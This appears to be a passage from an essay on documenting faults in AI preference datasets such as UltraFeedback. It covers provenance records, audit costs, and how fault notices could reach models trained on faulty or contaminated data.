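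Rules that apply only to published data also encourage developers to keep their data secret. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* compares reward models to the used cars in George Akerlof's 1970 paper. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, sellers of good cars can't get a fair price and leave the market. Likewise, only developers who publish their data can get a contamination flag, so the easiest way to avoid one is to publish nothing. The essay proposes that leaderboards label every model as open-source, open-weight or closed. Closed models would then be visibly marked too, and readers would be less likely to mistake a missing flag for clean data.

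### What it would cost

The measured harm from known faults is small. Notus scored about the same as Zephyr, and the Skywork reward models did slightly better after the repair. Leaked questions distorted a popular leaderboard for a while, but none of these harms compares with the roughly $990 million spent on research on two false cell lines. The most serious effect in the experiments was a reward model that scored 8.9% on safety questions. That result came from Chatbot Arena votes that were honestly cast and recorded, so a register of faults would leave them out.

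The case for requiring records therefore also depends on their being quick to fill in. Suppose that a record takes three hours to fill in, and that one which exposes a fault saves the dataset's users 80 hours of wasted work in total. The records then save as much time as they take if about one in 27 exposes a fault. Records for a dataset with hundreds of users should easily save more time than that, but those for a dataset that three people download probably won't. It would make sense to require records only for datasets above a certain number of downloads.

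Compulsory audits are harder to justify. A reader would need to check 299 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of the data. This would take about 15 hours at three minutes per pair, and much longer if the reader also checked facts carefully. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a well-known set of scanned documents, recommends checking for duplicates during construction, when they are easy to prevent, because an audit afterwards is expensive. It also recommends that dataset makers publish their annotation guidelines, an error rate and the method used to measure it. For preference data, the method matters even more than the rate, because estimates for HH-RLHF range from about 4% to 39%.

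### A provenance record for UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is better documented than most preference datasets. The facts are public but scattered across a paper, a dataset card, a company's posts and several discussion pages. A record would put them in one place:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4 in 2023, with over a million pieces of feedback on about 250,000 answers. No human labels |
| Instructions | A written scale from 1 to 5 for each of four aspects; separately, a critique with an overall score from 1 to 10. Safety not rated |
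| Answer authors | Four models per prompt from a pool of 17, each following a randomly chosen principle |
| Prompt sources | Six earlier datasets, including all of TruthfulQA |
| Licence | MIT for the dataset. Effect of OpenAI's terms on later users unclear |
| Version | First release, with faulty overall scores; repaired release under the same name. Revision code and hash needed |
| Known faults | About 2,000 false scores of 10 (since repaired); roughly 800 TruthfulQA questions (removed from some copies) |
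| Label error rate | No agreed figure. GPT-4 matched individual students 59.7% of the time |
| Derived datasets | Binarized sets from Hugging Face, Argilla and the Allen Institute; UltraMix; Skywork 80K, through ArmoRM's labels |
| Models | Zephyr, Tülu 2, Notus and dozens of others |

The figures for GPT-4's feedback come from Cui and colleagues' abstract. The entry should also name the exact release of GPT-4, because OpenAI updated the model during 2023 and a later check with a different release might give different verdicts.

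*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a machine-readable form for some of these fields. The dataset's maker states whether detailed instructions exist and picks the annotator type from a fixed list that includes human experts, an AI model and an automatic process. Because the list is fixed, loose wording alone couldn't lead someone to record GPT-4's labels as "human preferences". But the form allows only one choice, so it can't describe annotators who consult a language model before deciding, as those for *Skywork-Reward-V2* apparently could.

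The version field matters because small discrepancies are already appearing. Cui and colleagues' UltraFeedback paper reports 63,967 prompts, while a Stanford catalogue lists the dataset with 63,932. The missing 35 could be duplicates, failed downloads or a different release, and without a hash nobody can tell which. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* describes a similar problem with Iris, a small set of flower measurements that students had used for years before people discovered that several well-known versions contained different measurements.

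A binarized dataset needs its own record that lists the version of the source dataset, the rule for choosing each pair and how ties are broken. Such a record would have made clear which scores Zephyr's pairs came from.

### How a notice could reach descendants

A fault notice is most useful if it also reaches the datasets and models made from the faulty data. With the tools that already exist, it could work like this:

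1. Someone reports the fault with the evidence and the hashes of the affected pairs.
2. A reviewer checks the report and gives the dataset's makers a chance to answer.
3. The host attaches the notice to the dataset and to every copy that contains the same pairs.
4. A program finds the models and datasets that declare the faulty one as a source and posts the notice on their pages.
5. The program repeats the search for each of those, and so on down the line.

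The monitor on Hugging Face already posts notices about new models on the dataset's page, so the main change would be to post notices about the dataset on the models' pages as well.

How far a notice travels depends on how many owners declare their sources. If 80% do, a notice gets through one link 80% of the time, but through four links, the number between Nectar and GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B, only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If only half do, it gets through four links 6% of the time. Agents like those of Li and colleagues could fill some gaps by reading documentation, but not where an owner never mentioned the source.

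The notice also has to state less with each step away from the fault:

| Descendant | What the notice can establish | What the owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset with copied pairs | Which of its pairs are faulty | Remove or repair them and release a new version |
| Model trained on the pairs | That it trained on faulty pairs, but not that it behaves worse | Test the affected behaviour, retrain, or add a note |
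| Dataset labelled by such a model | That some labels may be affected | Have an unrelated judge check a sample |
| Merged model | That a parent saw the test questions | Merge again without that parent, or stop reporting that test |

For a model like Zephyr, the note might read, "This model was trained on pairs chosen by UltraFeedback's overall scores before the scores were repaired. The errors affected about 3% of prompts. Their effect on this model is unknown." Retraining is often practical too, since a run like Zephyr's takes 32 to 64 processor-hours. But many owners have lost interest or deleted their accounts, so the host would have to add the note for them.

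The tone of a notice also matters. One participant in the Hugging Face discussion worried that flagging and hiding models would create too much suspicion around them, even though some contaminated models were robust and their makers deserved credit. The short notices that Horbach and Halffman propose for articles, which let readers decide what the consequences are, would suit models too. People would also start to ignore notices if there were too many, so a notice should go on the original model's page and not on every compressed copy.

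### Proposals with and without published advocates

Several of these ideas have support in print, although much of it concerns image datasets or tests:

| Proposal | Published advocate |
|---|---|
| Reports on withdrawn datasets, permanent identifiers and a central repository | Luccioni and colleagues |
| Similar reports for faulty tests | *Deprecating Benchmarks* |
| A notice in the place where the dataset used to be | *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* |
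| Checks for withdrawn datasets by authors and conferences | Peng and colleagues |
| Standard fields for the annotator and the instructions | *Datasheets Aren't Enough* |
| A measured error rate | *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* |
| Screening new data by its lineage | Li and colleagues |
| Labels that show whether a model's data is public | *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* |
| A register of faulty preference pairs | None; follows from the cell line register |
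| A warning at download | None; follows from the failure of registers that people must look up |
| Notices passed on to trained models | None; Horbach and Halffman propose them for articles |
| Provenance records as a condition of research grants | None; follows from funders' rules on cell lines |

Luccioni and colleagues looked to the retraction of journal articles for guidance. That comparison fits a dataset that its makers withdraw entirely, but cell lines are a better guide for a dataset that stays in use under a trusted name.

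The download warning is the easiest of the untested ideas to try. A host could show it to a random half of the people who request a faulty version and count how many in each half switch to the repaired one. If 10% would switch without the warning and 20% would switch with it, about 200 people in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference.
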